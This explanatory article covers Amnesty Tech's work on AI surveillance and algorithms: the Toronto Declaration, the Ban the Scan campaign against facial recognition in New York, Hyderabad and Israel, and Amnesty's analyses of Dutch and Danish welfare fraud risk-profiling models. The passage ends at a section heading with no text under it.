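# Amnesty Tech: Amnesty International's campaigns on AI surveillance and algorithms

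## What is Amnesty Tech, and how does it judge an algorithm?

Amnesty Tech is the technology and human rights programme of Amnesty International, a membership movement that campaigns against human rights abuses. Its researchers, technologists, campaigners and policy advisers investigate how governments and companies use digital systems. They judge those uses by international human rights law, the treaties and court rulings that limit how states may treat people. Much of their work concerns algorithms, the step-by-step procedures computers use to sort, score or select. A police force may use one to pick a face out of a crowd, and a welfare office may use one to choose which claimants to investigate. Amnesty has concluded that some of these uses would be unlawful under any set of rules, and it has asked governments to ban them.

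Amnesty Tech's parent organisation, Amnesty International, counts 10 million people in its movement. According to its *Automating Suspicion* (2026), the organisation is independent of governments and economic interests and gets most of its money from members and individual donors. Its central body, the International Secretariat in London, runs research and campaigns across borders, while national sections work in their own countries.

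### How the programme grew

Sara Baker reconstructed the programme's history from interviews with its staff in 2020 for *The Journey of Amnesty Tech*, a study for the non-profit the Engine Room. The Arab Spring had shown what protesters could do with social media, and in 2012 Amnesty hired Tanya O'Carroll as its first project officer for technology and human rights. Her first project was Panic Button, an app that let activists alert trusted contacts from their phones. It produced false alerts, and Amnesty later retired it. Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of documents on mass surveillance persuaded senior managers that they needed a permanent team.

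Even then the team grew slowly. O'Carroll and her allies needed about a year and a half to secure one and a half posts, and another year to reach three people. Most Amnesty researchers regarded surveillance as an occupational hazard of human rights work. O'Carroll's team had to convince them that it was itself a violation, to be documented just as they would document an unlawful detention. A larger research programme followed in 2018, and by mid-2020 the team had 15 people in seven countries.

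Amnesty Tech's work on algorithms began under Anna Bacciarelli. She also led the analysis behind Amnesty's call for a ban on facial recognition surveillance, according to her Human Rights Watch staff biography, *Anna Bacciarelli*. Damini Satija later joined to set up the Algorithmic Accountability Lab, which investigates public-sector algorithms, at first mainly in welfare. ACLU's undated author page, *News & Commentary written by Damini Satija*, describes her as interim director of the whole 30-person programme, but that title is out of date, since Amnesty International (2025) named her as Programme Director in December 2025. Likhita Banerji was head of the Lab by May 2026, according to JURIST's *Amnesty International raises concerns about use of unlawful data collection systems*.

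The Lab employs data scientists alongside human rights researchers and specialists in economic and social rights. A separate team, the Security Lab, investigates cyber-attacks on activists and journalists, especially those that use spyware, which secretly gives an attacker access to a phone. Other staff work with young people on online safety and campaign against the business model of companies such as Meta and Google, which earn money by tracking their users.

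National sections do some of the algorithm work themselves. Alexander Laufer, a researcher in the Dutch section, spoke for Amnesty in its press release for *Automating Suspicion*, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026). The British section has advertised for its own technology lead.

Members and individual donors pay for most of Amnesty's work, but this is much less clearly true of Amnesty Tech. O'Carroll and her colleagues won approval for the programme partly by promising that it would cost the organisation nothing extra. The German section paid for three early posts, and foundations came in after that. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for Amnesty Tech* began with $400,000 for the two years to April 2022, followed by grants of $550,000 to May 2024 and $650,000 to May 2026. In 2024 Luminate, another philanthropic organisation, committed $350,000 over 34 months,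 according to its *Amnesty International* page. Amnesty's 2026 job advertisement, *Programme Coordinator (4201)*, describes Amnesty Tech as "a largely restricted funded programme", which means that donors have tied most of the money to stated purposes.

Some of the money comes indirectly from the technology industry. The Security Lab receives a grant from the Spyware Accountability Initiative, a fund to which Apple and the software company Okta have contributed. In Axios' *Apple, Okta and others help human rights groups fight spyware* (2024), a Ford Foundation officer says that contributors have no say in who receives the grants. Amnesty International's briefing *Breaking up with Big Tech* (2025) still lists Apple among five dominant companies and argues for tackling their market power.

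### The Toronto Declaration

Amnesty set out its general approach to algorithms in May 2018 in the Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*. It wrote the text with Access Now, another international human rights organisation, and with advice from a committee of activists and academics. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed it. The Declaration covers machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from data instead of receiving them from a programmer. Companies and governments were then drafting many statements of "AI ethics". Amnesty and Access Now answered that binding law already existed, and the Declaration argues how that law applies to machine learning without creating new duties.

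States have the heavier obligations. A public body should check a machine learning system for discriminatory effects before buying it and for as long as it is in use, and people from the affected groups should have real decision-making power in design and review. The body should tell the public where it uses such systems, explain how they reach decisions, and let independent experts audit them. States keep all their obligations when they hire contractors, and they must also regulate private companies by law.

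Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights whether or not a government enforces it. Under the Declaration, companies meet this responsibility through due diligence. They look for discriminatory outcomes, correct the model or its training data, and publish the risks they found and what they did about them. Outside auditors should review systems with a significant risk of abuse. People harmed by a system must have a remedy, which may include compensation and penalties for those responsible.

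Nearly all of this consists of safeguards, and Amnesty and Access Now even urged states to promote machine learning where it helps people, for instance in medical diagnosis. But two clauses rule out some uses entirely. States should not use "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can properly scrutinise, in high-risk settings. A company should not deploy a system if it finds the risk of discrimination too high or impossible to reduce. Amnesty's later calls for bans extend these two clauses.

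### The legal test, in a crowded square

Human rights law allows states to restrict many rights, including privacy, on certain conditions. Amnesty checks these conditions one at a time. In a hypothetical example of how they work, a man steals a handbag, and the police have his photograph. They put cameras around the city's main square and connect them to facial recognition software, which compares faces in images with a database of faces to find likely matches. Each day 20,000 people cross the square, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in every thousand, which produces 20 false alarms. If the software also flags the thief when he walks past, 20 of the 21 people flagged that day are innocent.

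The police need a clear law that authorizes the scanning. A general power to "prevent crime" is a weak basis because nobody reading it could tell when the police may scan a crowd or how long they may keep the images.

The next question is whether the aim is legitimate. Catching a thief is, so the city passes easily. Amnesty rarely contests this step, and in *Automating Suspicion* it accepts that reducing crime and fraud are proper goals. But it worries that such a goal can become a cover for watching whole communities. If the cameras stay on after the arrest, the theft is no longer the reason they are running.

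A measure is necessary only if it is a suitable way to reach the aim and no less harmful way is available. In this case, that depends on whether the thief ever crosses this square, and whether an officer could instead watch the shop's own recording or knock at his last known address. The city probably fails this test.

If it does not, and scanning is the only way, proportionality still requires that the gain outweigh the harm. The handbag must be weighed against 20,000 face scans a day, 20 people whom officers may stop for nothing, and an unknown number who will stay away from the next demonstration in the square. The balance would look different if officers were searching for a kidnapped child and scanned for only two hours. Much of the disagreement between Amnesty and its opponents is about how to weigh the gain against the harm.

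Discrimination is a separate question, and it can be direct or indirect. If the police scanned only people of one ethnic group, that would be direct discrimination, which means worse treatment because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination arises when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. If a minority makes up a tenth of the crowd but receives 12 of the 20 false alarms, its members face a false alarm more than thirteen times as often as everyone else, even though the software processes every face the same way. The law presumes that such a difference is discriminatory unless the state shows a legitimate aim and proportionate means. Where the difference follows race or ethnicity, the European Court of Human Rights accepts only "very weighty reasons", which states seldom have.

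The disadvantage can be much harder to see in risk profiling, which assesses whether a person or group is likely to break a law or rule before anyone has established a breach. Removing ethnicity from the data does not necessarily prevent it, since a postcode may serve as a proxy, a seemingly neutral piece of data that correlates with the protected trait. Removing the postcode may not be enough either. Amnesty International points out that each variable can correlate only weakly with ethnicity while the profile as a whole still affects one group most severely. For example, spending patterns, living arrangements and missed medical appointments may together reveal a person's ethnicity.

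Last, people wronged by an algorithm must have a remedy. A woman whom officers wrongly stopped in the square must be able to find out that software picked her, challenge the decision and obtain redress. She can't exercise that right in practice if the police keep no record of false alarms.

### Safeguards or a ban

Better software would help the city with only part of this test. If the error rate fell tenfold, there would be two false alarms a day instead of 20, but the cameras would still scan all 20,000 people. Amnesty asks for a ban when it believes that, as with this scanning, no safeguard could remove the fault without removing the system itself. It takes that view of facial recognition, the target of its Ban the Scan campaign. It applies the same reasoning to some generative AI, which produces text or images. Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* concludes that standalone systems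 built on unlawful web scraping, the bulk copying of online data, invade privacy by design.

*Automating Suspicion* contains the fullest version of the argument, directed at risk profiling. Records of past crime and fraud reflect whom officials chose to check, and officials checked marginalised groups more. A person's "risk of fraud" also can't be observed directly, so designers train their systems on a substitute, such as honest mistakes on a benefit form. In Amnesty's view, human review comes too late to fix this, because people selected for extra scrutiny are already being treated as suspects, and reviewers tend to defer to the system. The extra checks then uncover more violations in the selected group, and those results can become training data for the next system.

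Amnesty concludes from this that risk profiling can never be proportionate in law enforcement, migration or social security. It wants states to prohibit the development, sale and use of such systems in these areas, including simple rule-based scoring, even when a person makes the final decision. States could instead check claims at random, simplify their forms, and open fraud investigations only on concrete evidence about an individual. For other fields, such as fraud detection in banking, Amnesty asks for independent impact assessments, public registers, notice to the people affected and routes of appeal. It also wants whoever uses a system in those fields to suspend it unless they can show that it is compatible with human rights.

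Amnesty's scientific support comes from a survey of 133 peer-reviewed publications and advice from nine academic experts. It also sought out studies and experts more favourable to prediction, but ran no new tests of any system. It describes the evidence inconsistently, writing in some places that research has "debunked" the prediction of crime and fraud, and in others that the effectiveness of risk profiling is "at best, subject to debate". Justifying a ban on every such system would seem to require the stronger claim. Amnesty does have a legal answer, since the state must justify unequal treatment and an unresolved debate may not be enough to do so. But this answer relies on the state bearing the burden of proof, and it would weaken if a government produced good evidence for a particular system.

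Supporters of these tools maintain that algorithms make decisions more objective and consistent, and direct scarce inspectors to where they are most useful. They argue that the right response to errors is regulation. A law could set a minimum accuracy for every ethnic group, require a trained officer to confirm each match, and confine the technology to serious crimes with a judge's approval. Police could then use it to search for a kidnapper but not a handbag thief. Supporters can also cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors states' compliance with the main treaty on civil and political rights and has written that "not every differentiation of treatment will constitute discrimination". Whether a difference is justified depends on the details of the case, as Amnesty itself acknowledges, and a general ban would decide every case in advance. Officials who choose suspects without software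 also have prejudices, and their intuitions are harder to test than a program.

Amnesty would replace the program with random checks, which don't depend on hunches. Governments object that a profile finds more fraud per check than random selection does. Amnesty considers that a shallow measure, because a higher hit rate does not show that fraud has fallen. This reply is reasonable for welfare, where an office can choose cases at random, but it doesn't apply to the police in the square, who are looking for one particular man. There Amnesty has to argue from proportionality and claim that no search is important enough to justify scanning everyone who passes.

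The British government has taken the opposite position. In January 2026, the Home Office announced £140 million for a policing programme called PoliceAI, which includes 40 new real-time facial recognition units, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026).

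## What did the Ban the Scan campaign find, and what did it change?

Amnesty launched Ban the Scan in New York in January 2021 and planned to take it to other countries later that year. According to Amnesty International's *Ban dangerous facial recognition technology that amplifies racist policing*, its partners included the New York Civil Liberties Union, the city's Public Advocate, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a local privacy group that sues public bodies. The campaign demanded a total ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance by police and other government agencies. Digital Watch's *Amnesty International and other NGOs calls for ban on facial recognition technologies* lists the two laws this would require: a state bill, S79, against police use, and a city ban covering every agency, which the City Council had not yet introduced. Boston, Portland and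 San Francisco had already banned police use.

The campaign's first case was Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser. In August 2020, dozens of New York Police Department (NYPD) officers tried to enter his apartment and arrest him for allegedly assaulting an officer by shouting into a megaphone. Footage showed one officer holding a facial recognition report that matched Ingram's face to an Instagram photo. The officers left after Ingram live-streamed the standoff and a crowd gathered.

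The NYPD usually searches for one face at a time rather than scanning everyone in a crowded square. According to the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, an officer sends a photo of an unknown suspect to a specialist unit, which uses software to compare the face with a repository of arrest and parole photos. Police policy prohibits searching other images without special approval.

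### What better accuracy would fix

Amnesty objected that facial recognition software misidentifies people, especially Black people, and that even a system that made no mistakes would be a tool of mass surveillance.

The first objection had good support when the campaign began. In December 2019 the US standards agency NIST found that several popular algorithms were far more likely to misidentify people of colour, especially Black women, than white men (Bitzionis, 2021). The software has since improved, and since a revision in November 2023 the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) policy has cited "major improvements" in accuracy. But the improvement is uneven. In December 2025 the UK Home Office released the results of the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the program that British police were using to search custody photos. At one setting, the program returned a false match in 5.5% of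 searches for Black people who were not in the database, 4% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in testing.

Laboratory rates also don't measure what officers do with a match. In April 2025 the NYPD arrested Trevis Williams for public lewdness after a facial recognition search. Williams is 6 foot 2 and says the man they wanted was 5 foot 6. He spent two days in custody before the case collapsed, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests because they treated possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate. Both better software and better police work would make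 such cases rarer.

Neither would answer the second objection, because Ingram was not complaining that the software had picked the wrong man. A perfect system would have spared Williams, but it would still have found Ingram and anyone else at the protest whose face the police chose to search. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, likewise argues that the technology is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is accurate. If anything, accuracy makes this worry more serious, because people have more reason to stay away from a demonstration if the police can reliably name them.

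One could reply that searching for one suspect after a crime is not mass surveillance. The strength of that reply depends on how many people the cameras capture and what prompts officers to run a search. Amnesty investigated the first with a camera survey and the second with a lawsuit.

### Counting the cameras

The survey, Decode Surveillance NYC, began in May 2021 and ran for ten weeks. Volunteers looked at Google Street View images of intersections and tagged every surveillance camera they could see. They recorded whether each camera was on a building, a street fixture (a streetlight, traffic signal or pole), or something else. For cameras on street fixtures, they also recorded the type, since a dome camera there probably belonged to the police or the transport department. Three people labelled each intersection, and Amnesty used the median of their counts so one careless volunteer could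 not distort the result.

In June 2021 Amnesty International published an initial count of 15,280 cameras: 3,590 in Manhattan, 8,220 in Brooklyn and 3,470 in the Bronx (*Surveillance city*, 2021). The most heavily watched neighbourhood was East New York in Brooklyn, where Bitzionis reports 577 cameras and a population that is 54% Black and 30% Hispanic. By the end of the project, more than 7,000 volunteers had covered 43,406 intersections across the city and found 25,536 cameras (Amnesty International, *Decode Surveillance NYC Methodology*, 2022).

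Amnesty's camera count is almost certainly too low. Three experienced volunteers and the project lead re-examined 104 intersections, and their results suggested that the original volunteers had found only 24% to 46% of the cameras on buildings and 23% to 100% of those on street fixtures. Amnesty did not correct its totals because these estimates were so imprecise.

About 87% of the 25,536 cameras were on buildings, and Amnesty presumed that most of these were private. Only 3,317 were on street fixtures, and 2,266 of those were dome cameras. The study's statistical analysis used only public cameras, so its results don't describe most of the cameras.

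For that part, Damon Wischik, an independent data scientist, compared the cameras with census data and police records of stop-and-frisk, the practice of stopping people in the street and sometimes searching them. He worked with census tracts, small areas of a few thousand people, and left out those with 250 residents or fewer. He gave each public camera a viewing radius of 120 metres and counted overlapping views only once, which produced an "effective" number of cameras per 1,000 residents. He then modelled the stop rate λ in each tract with a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events:

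log λ = α + β × (camera level) + γ × (Black or Hispanic share)

Here β measures how stops vary with cameras in tracts of similar racial make-up, and γ measures how stops vary with race in tracts with similar camera levels. Both were positive and statistically significant in every borough. For Queens in 2019, γ was 0.83, so a tract with only Black or Hispanic residents would have about 2.3 times the stop rate of an all-white one. The size of β is less certain. Amnesty's text gives 0.02, or 2% more stops for each extra effective camera per 1,000 residents, but the printed output of a slightly fuller model gives 0.204, or about 23%, so the text probably contains a misprint. In a simpler model of the four boroughs outside Manhattan, each extra effective camera per 1,000 residents is associated with about 0.5 more stops per 1,000.

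Wischik next tested whether camera levels were linked to the racial makeup of a tract. He divided tracts into two groups, with high and low camera levels, and used logistic regression to estimate the odds of a tract being in the high group. The table converts his coefficients into odds for a tract with only Black or Hispanic residents relative to an all-white one. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if none existed, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

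| Borough | Odds of a high camera level | p-value | p-value after adding income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queens | 2.0 times | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Brooklyn | 1.7 times | 0.027 | 0.065 |
| Bronx | 3.7 times | 0.053 | 0.070 |
| Staten Island | 5.3 times | 0.082 | 0.15 |
| Manhattan | 0.17 times | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Amnesty International's public summary, *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine*, reports that in the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, areas with a higher proportion of non-white residents had more cameras. This is a generous reading, because the Bronx result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only the Queens result remains significant once the model includes income. The summary also leaves out Manhattan, where the link is strongest but areas with a higher proportion of non-white residents had fewer cameras. Amnesty's methodology plausibly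 attributes this to Manhattan's many commuters and visitors, since camera placement there may depend more on crowds than on residents. But the number of passers-by may matter in the other boroughs too. "Non-white" is also imprecise, since the calculation leaves out Asian residents.

The link between cameras and stops is much firmer, though it doesn't show that either causes the other. The models don't account for crime rates, and police may send both officers and cameras to places with more reported crime. Wischik also checked whether officers in heavily watched areas stopped more innocent people, and found no correlation.

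The study's main limit is that it counted cameras whose footage the police could search, not the searches they made. For example, Amnesty calculated that police cameras covered an entire sample walk from the subway to the 2020 protests in Washington Square Park. Officers could therefore have captured a marcher's face, but the finding doesn't show that they ever tried to identify them. The NYPD's *Digital Cameras* (2026) policy does allow officers to use stills from police cameras in facial recognition searches. To use footage from private cameras, the police must first get access to it.

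### What the police records showed

To learn about actual searches, Amnesty asked the NYPD in September 2020 for records of its surveillance of that year's Black Lives Matter protests. The department refused, and in 2021 S.T.O.P. and a law firm sued on Amnesty's behalf. Biometric Update's *Rebuffed by NYPD, Amnesty sues to learn biometric surveillance details* reports that they wanted documents on the purchase, cost and use of facial recognition, and on drones and devices that track phones. The police argued that producing so much material would be a burden. Justice Laurence Love rejected this in 2022 and ordered them to disclose more than 2,700 records.

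Amnesty and S.T.O.P. published their first findings in November 2025. According to Amnesty International's *USA* (2025), the NYPD had spent more than $5 million on facial recognition in 2019 and 2020, and had stopped tracking the technology's accuracy in 2015 after finding the error rate too high. If so, the department had no up-to-date error rate with which to answer the first objection.

The records also show what could trigger a search. On New Year's Eve 2019, officers ran one on two men in Times Square after someone complained that they were not dancing and had no women with them, and that one had shouted into his phone in "a Middle Eastern language". That night they also used the software on people who had posted that New Year's Eve in Times Square "is da BOMB". In April 2020 they identified two singers because of the content of a music video. Officers also worked with the US Marshals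 Service to have an outside firm examine a private Instagram account, which broke the NYPD's own policy.

Some cases are less clear-cut. In June 2020 police searched for a protester who had written "cops should die". Amnesty treats the post as hyperbole, but an officer could reasonably want to know who wrote it. Two campaigning organisations also chose which cases to highlight, so we can't tell from them how common such searches were among the 22,000 cases in which the NYPD used the technology between 2016 and 2019. Justice Love ruled only on whether the public could see the records, not on whether the surveillance was lawful. Still, the search for the two men in Times Square is strong evidence for Amnesty's second objection, since nobody had reported a crime.

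The NYPD defends its use of facial recognition by saying that a match is only a lead. According to its public information page, trained staff review the results, and officers may not arrest anyone on a match alone. In 2019, by its count, the specialist unit received 9,850 requests and found 2,510 possible matches, including some in 68 murder and 66 rape investigations. The department also said it knew of no false arrests in the city based on a match. The murder and rape figures make a serious case for the technology, although they count investigations with possible matches, not solved crimes. The claim about false arrests is harder to maintain now that the Legal Aid Society has counted seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years, including Williams's.

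### Hyderabad, Hebron and East Jerusalem

Amnesty took the campaign to Hyderabad, India, in 2021. Volunteers mapped cameras there as they had in New York, and Amnesty estimated that the cameras covered more than half of the area it sampled in two neighbourhoods, Kala Pathar and Kishan Bagh. Police were also photographing people in the street. In May 2021 officers stopped S.Q. Masood, a Muslim activist, told him to take off his Covid mask and photographed him when he refused. With support from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, he challenged the state's use of facial recognition in the Telangana High Court. He argued, on the same tests that Amnesty applies, that no law authorised it and that it was neither necessary nor proportionate. In January 2022 the court told the state government to respond.

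The campaign's most serious accusations concern Israel. Amnesty's May 2023 report *Automated Apartheid* describes a system called Red Wolf at Israeli military checkpoints in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. According to the report, cameras scan Palestinians as they enter a checkpoint, and the software compares their faces with a database that contains only Palestinians. The system can bar a person from passing, and it adds new faces without consent. Residents of some streets must pass through a checkpoint to reach their homes. In East Jerusalem, Amnesty's researchers mapped cameras around the Old City and Sheikh Jarrah and found one or two every five metres in places. Israeli police run Mabat 2000, a camera network in the Old City that has been capable of facial recognition since a 2017 upgrade.

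Amnesty relied on fieldwork and interviews with Palestinian residents in 2022, open-source material, and testimony from Israeli soldiers and veterans supplied by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation of former soldiers. Its description of Red Wolf depends heavily on the soldiers' testimony, since residents can see the cameras and turnstiles but not the database behind them. Amnesty concluded that the technology helps to maintain a system of apartheid, a charge Israel rejects. The Israeli military neither confirmed nor denied that Red Wolf exists. It told the New York Times that it could not discuss its intelligence capabilities, and that it carries out necessary security operations while trying to limit the harm to Palestinians' daily lives.

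If the database holds only Palestinians, Amnesty's complaint about Hebron is one of direct discrimination, which better accuracy would not fix. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) includes Israel and the occupied territories among its examples of authoritarian facial recognition, along with Brazil and the United Kingdom.

### Shops and homes before the police

In New York, the coalition turned to goals that looked easier to achieve. In April 2023, council members introduced two bills against biometric surveillance, one covering residential buildings and the other covering places open to the public, such as shops and arenas. Seventeen groups, including Amnesty, began a public campaign for both bills that October, according to S.T.O.P.'s *17 Civil Rights Groups Launch NYC Campaign To Ban Facial Recognition* (2023). Advocates were still asking the council to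 introduce the original demand, a ban on government use.

The housing bill had a local precedent from 2019, when tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn forced their landlord to drop a plan for facial recognition at the entrances. The best-known example in the campaign for the other bill was Madison Square Garden, where the owner had used facial recognition to turn away lawyers from firms that were suing the company.

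By November 2025 both bills had a majority of the council as sponsors, but neither became law, and members introduced new versions in 2026. The bill on public venues has the better prospects. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reports that in August it had 28 sponsors among the 51 members and the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration. It would let customers sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation. The bill still needed the endorsement of the Speaker, Julie Menin. On 13 November S.T.O.P. was still calling on the council to pass such a ban.

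The state ban on police use has not passed either. The Ban the Scan coalition's website, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, listed four active state bills in late 2026, covering police, landlords, public venues and schools. Nearly six years after its launch, the campaign has won disclosure and many sponsors in New York but has not secured a ban.

The NYPD therefore continues to use facial recognition under its own policy, which it revised in February 2026 to comply with a stronger city transparency law. On 17 November 2026 the city's police inspector general found that the department largely complied with transparency rules but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping for the technology. The police replied that they were reviewing the report.

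Police use of facial recognition was rising steeply before the campaign began, with half of the 22,000 cases from 2016 to 2019 occurring in 2019. It is unclear whether use has grown since. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a post by a company that sells facial recognition software, puts NYPD searches at about 26,000, a third of them without a supervisor's check, but this figure is a total rather than a yearly rate. The technology has also spread beyond the police. In 2025 the Legal Aid Society sued the city's fire department for records after finding that the department had used Clearview AI, a search engine built on photos scraped from the web, in a case arising from a protest. The court had dismissed the case against the protester, Zuhdi Ahmed.

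## What did Amnesty find inside welfare fraud algorithms?

Welfare offices that use risk profiling score the people who claim a benefit and investigate those with the highest scores. They start without a suspect, unlike the New York police, who usually begin a face search with a suspect's photo. Amnesty examined risk profiling systems in the Netherlands in 2021 and in Denmark in 2024. In June 2026, it drew on both cases to argue that governments should abolish such systems.

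### How the Dutch model scored parents

The Dutch state reimburses part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the developers compared past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. The model used several dozen risk factors, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". An application received points for each factor it met, with more points for some factors than others, and the total was its risk score. The model also included a self-learning algorithm, which could change how it scored applications without a programmer's instruction. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials, who never learned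 why the score was high.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two parents with the same income and the same childcare bill apply on the same day:

| Factor | Anna (Dutch) | Maria (Portuguese) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 3 | 3 |
| Large claim | 2 | 2 |
| Not a Dutch citizen | 0 | 2 |
| Risk score | 5 | 7 |

If officials have time only for applications with six points or more, they will review Maria's and the system will approve Anna's, even if Maria's form is perfect and Anna forgot to sign her childcare contract. A foreign parent with a high income and a small claim would have scored only 2, so citizenship alone would not have been enough to select Maria. But citizenship is the only difference between her and Anna, and treating her worse because of it is direct discrimination unless the state can justify it.

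Officials also chose whom to investigate by nationality when they weren't using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, though the alert concerned at most 2.5% of them. Civil servants referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

Amnesty reconstructed the model from official documents, mainly a July 2020 report by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, so its description is hard for the government to dispute. The description shows that foreign citizenship raised a parent's score, but not how many more foreign parents were investigated as a result.

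The government replied that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International answered that a score based on whether someone is Dutch is based on nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike. Amnesty seems plainly right. The government also pointed out that the regulator had not found officials stopping benefits because of nationality. But Amnesty's complaint was that the model had already picked people partly by nationality before any official opened their files, not that officials then stopped benefits for that reason.

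Amnesty's further claim, that the model discriminated by ethnicity, needs more argument. The government said the model processed no data on race or ethnicity, and the law generally lists nationality and ethnicity as separate grounds. Dutch citizens from ethnic minorities would have received no points for citizenship. Amnesty bases its case on how the tax authorities used nationality. A state may ask about nationality to establish who is entitled to a benefit, but the authorities used it to estimate who was likely to break the rules, and Amnesty infers that they associated foreign origin with dishonesty. The Ghanaian search supports that inference about some officials, though it doesn't show why the developers put citizenship in the model.

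In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in this model. In April 2022 it fined them another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

### Why a high score was so costly

Tens of thousands of parents and children suffered in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

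A high score stopped a family's payments at once and sent the file to an official, who could demand more evidence without explaining what was missing. Much of the damage came from the rules that applied next. If a parent had missed a signature or paid their own share of the bill late, the authorities could reclaim everything the family had received, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If parents labelled as fraudsters had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" against them and refused to let them repay in instalments.

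These thresholds affected poor families most. The state covered up to 96% of childcare costs for low earners but only a third for high earners, so low earners had more to pay back. A single parent with two children and a full-time job on the minimum wage could receive more than €3,000 in one month. The authorities also had a motive to be harsh, because they had to seize enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection.

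If the authorities had selected parents at random but kept the same rules, they would still have ruined families over small mistakes, although foreign parents would not have been at greater risk. Milder rules might have limited the consequences of a high score to a few weeks' delay and a request for a signature, even if they had kept the model. A ban on risk profiling would therefore have changed who was selected, but not what happened to them afterwards.

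The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money. Amnesty objected that the scheme offered no redress for the discrimination itself. The government was still processing claims in 2025.

### The Danish models

In Denmark, the public authority Udbetaling Danmark (UDK) pays pensions, child allowances, housing benefits and other support, which the company ATP administers on its behalf. Their joint data unit merges government registers on income, housing, health, citizenship and family relationships, including data on people who live with claimants. Models then flag claimants with a high estimated risk of fraud or error and put them on a "wonderlist" for further investigation. UDK was reportedly using about 60 such models in 2019, according to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice*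 (2024).

Some of these models look for "unusual" households. A Danish single parent can receive more support than one with a partner, so UDK has a reason to look for couples who pretend to live apart. Amnesty objects that honest people also live in unusual ways. A married couple may keep separate homes because one of them is disabled, and several generations of a migrant family may share a flat. Another model, "Model Abroad", scores claimants on their ties to foreign countries. This could help UDK find people who have moved away and kept claiming, but migrants naturally have more such ties, even if they have never broken a rule.

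Amnesty conducted 34 interviews and two focus groups, surveyed 25 shelter caseworkers, and requested official records. These methods are well suited to learning what it is like to live under investigation, and Amnesty reports that constant scrutiny caused claimants significant stress and anxiety. But claimants and caseworkers can't see a model's scores, so their accounts are weak evidence of whether it flags migrants more often than other people. Testing that would require the code and data on outcomes, which the authorities refused to hand over.

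The Danish report therefore shows a risk of discrimination but does not measure how often it happens. Amnesty International is not always careful about this. One heading in its summary refers to a "heightened risk of algorithmic discrimination", but the text below it describes discrimination through the algorithms as already happening.

UDK replied that its data collection had a legal basis and that citizenship was not sensitive personal data. Neither point shows whether its models treat foreigners worse. Only UDK could settle this, so its refusal to release the data counts against it, but the refusal isn't evidence of what the data would show. Amnesty also argued that the Danish system may amount to social scoring, which EU law prohibits.

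### From two systems to all of them

*Automating Suspicion* extends the case against these two systems to risk profiling in general. Amnesty International compares welfare fraud with credit card fraud to show why welfare fraud is so hard to predict. Banks use algorithms to spot card fraud with some success because they can quickly get a reliable label for each case by asking the cardholder whether the payment was genuine. Welfare offices can't label cases as quickly, because fraud requires intent, which may take years and a court case to establish. Designers therefore use substitutes, such as the incorrect applications in the Dutch case.

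Profiles that leave out ethnicity can still single out minorities through proxies, but some systems use a protected trait directly. The Dutch foreign ministry scores applicants for short-stay visas on seven characteristics, including nationality, and examines those with high scores more closely.

Either way, the state must justify the difference in treatment. Amnesty relies on *D.H. and others v. Czech Republic*, in which the European Court of Human Rights considered tests that had placed Roma children in special schools. The court declined to rule on whether the tests were valid, but it noted the scientific debate over them and held that their results could not justify the unequal treatment. Amnesty concludes that disputed predictions of fraud can't justify it either. Saving money alone isn't a sufficient reason, since the EU's Court of Justice has rejected purely budgetary justifications.

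This is a serious legal argument, though the analogy is loose. The Czech tests determined a child's schooling, while a risk score may lead to nothing worse than a letter asking for a payslip. Amnesty also sets a very demanding scientific standard. It wants officials to treat every correlation as spurious until they have ruled out other explanations and shown a causal pathway. But a predictor can be useful without being a cause, as smoke is for detecting fire. Amnesty is more convincing when it says that a correlation nobody understands may fail without warning, and that claimants will suffer the consequences.

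Its definition of risk profiling is also not clear enough for a ban. Amnesty allows automated checks on individual facts, such as whether the income a claimant reports matches what their employer reports. Yet its main examples include Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly accused about 400,000 claimants of misreporting their income. Robodebt applied rigid rules to people's reported earnings and did not use AI. It looks more like a factual check done badly than a prediction about who might cheat, so a ban on risk profiling might not have stopped it.

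### The dispute over bias testing

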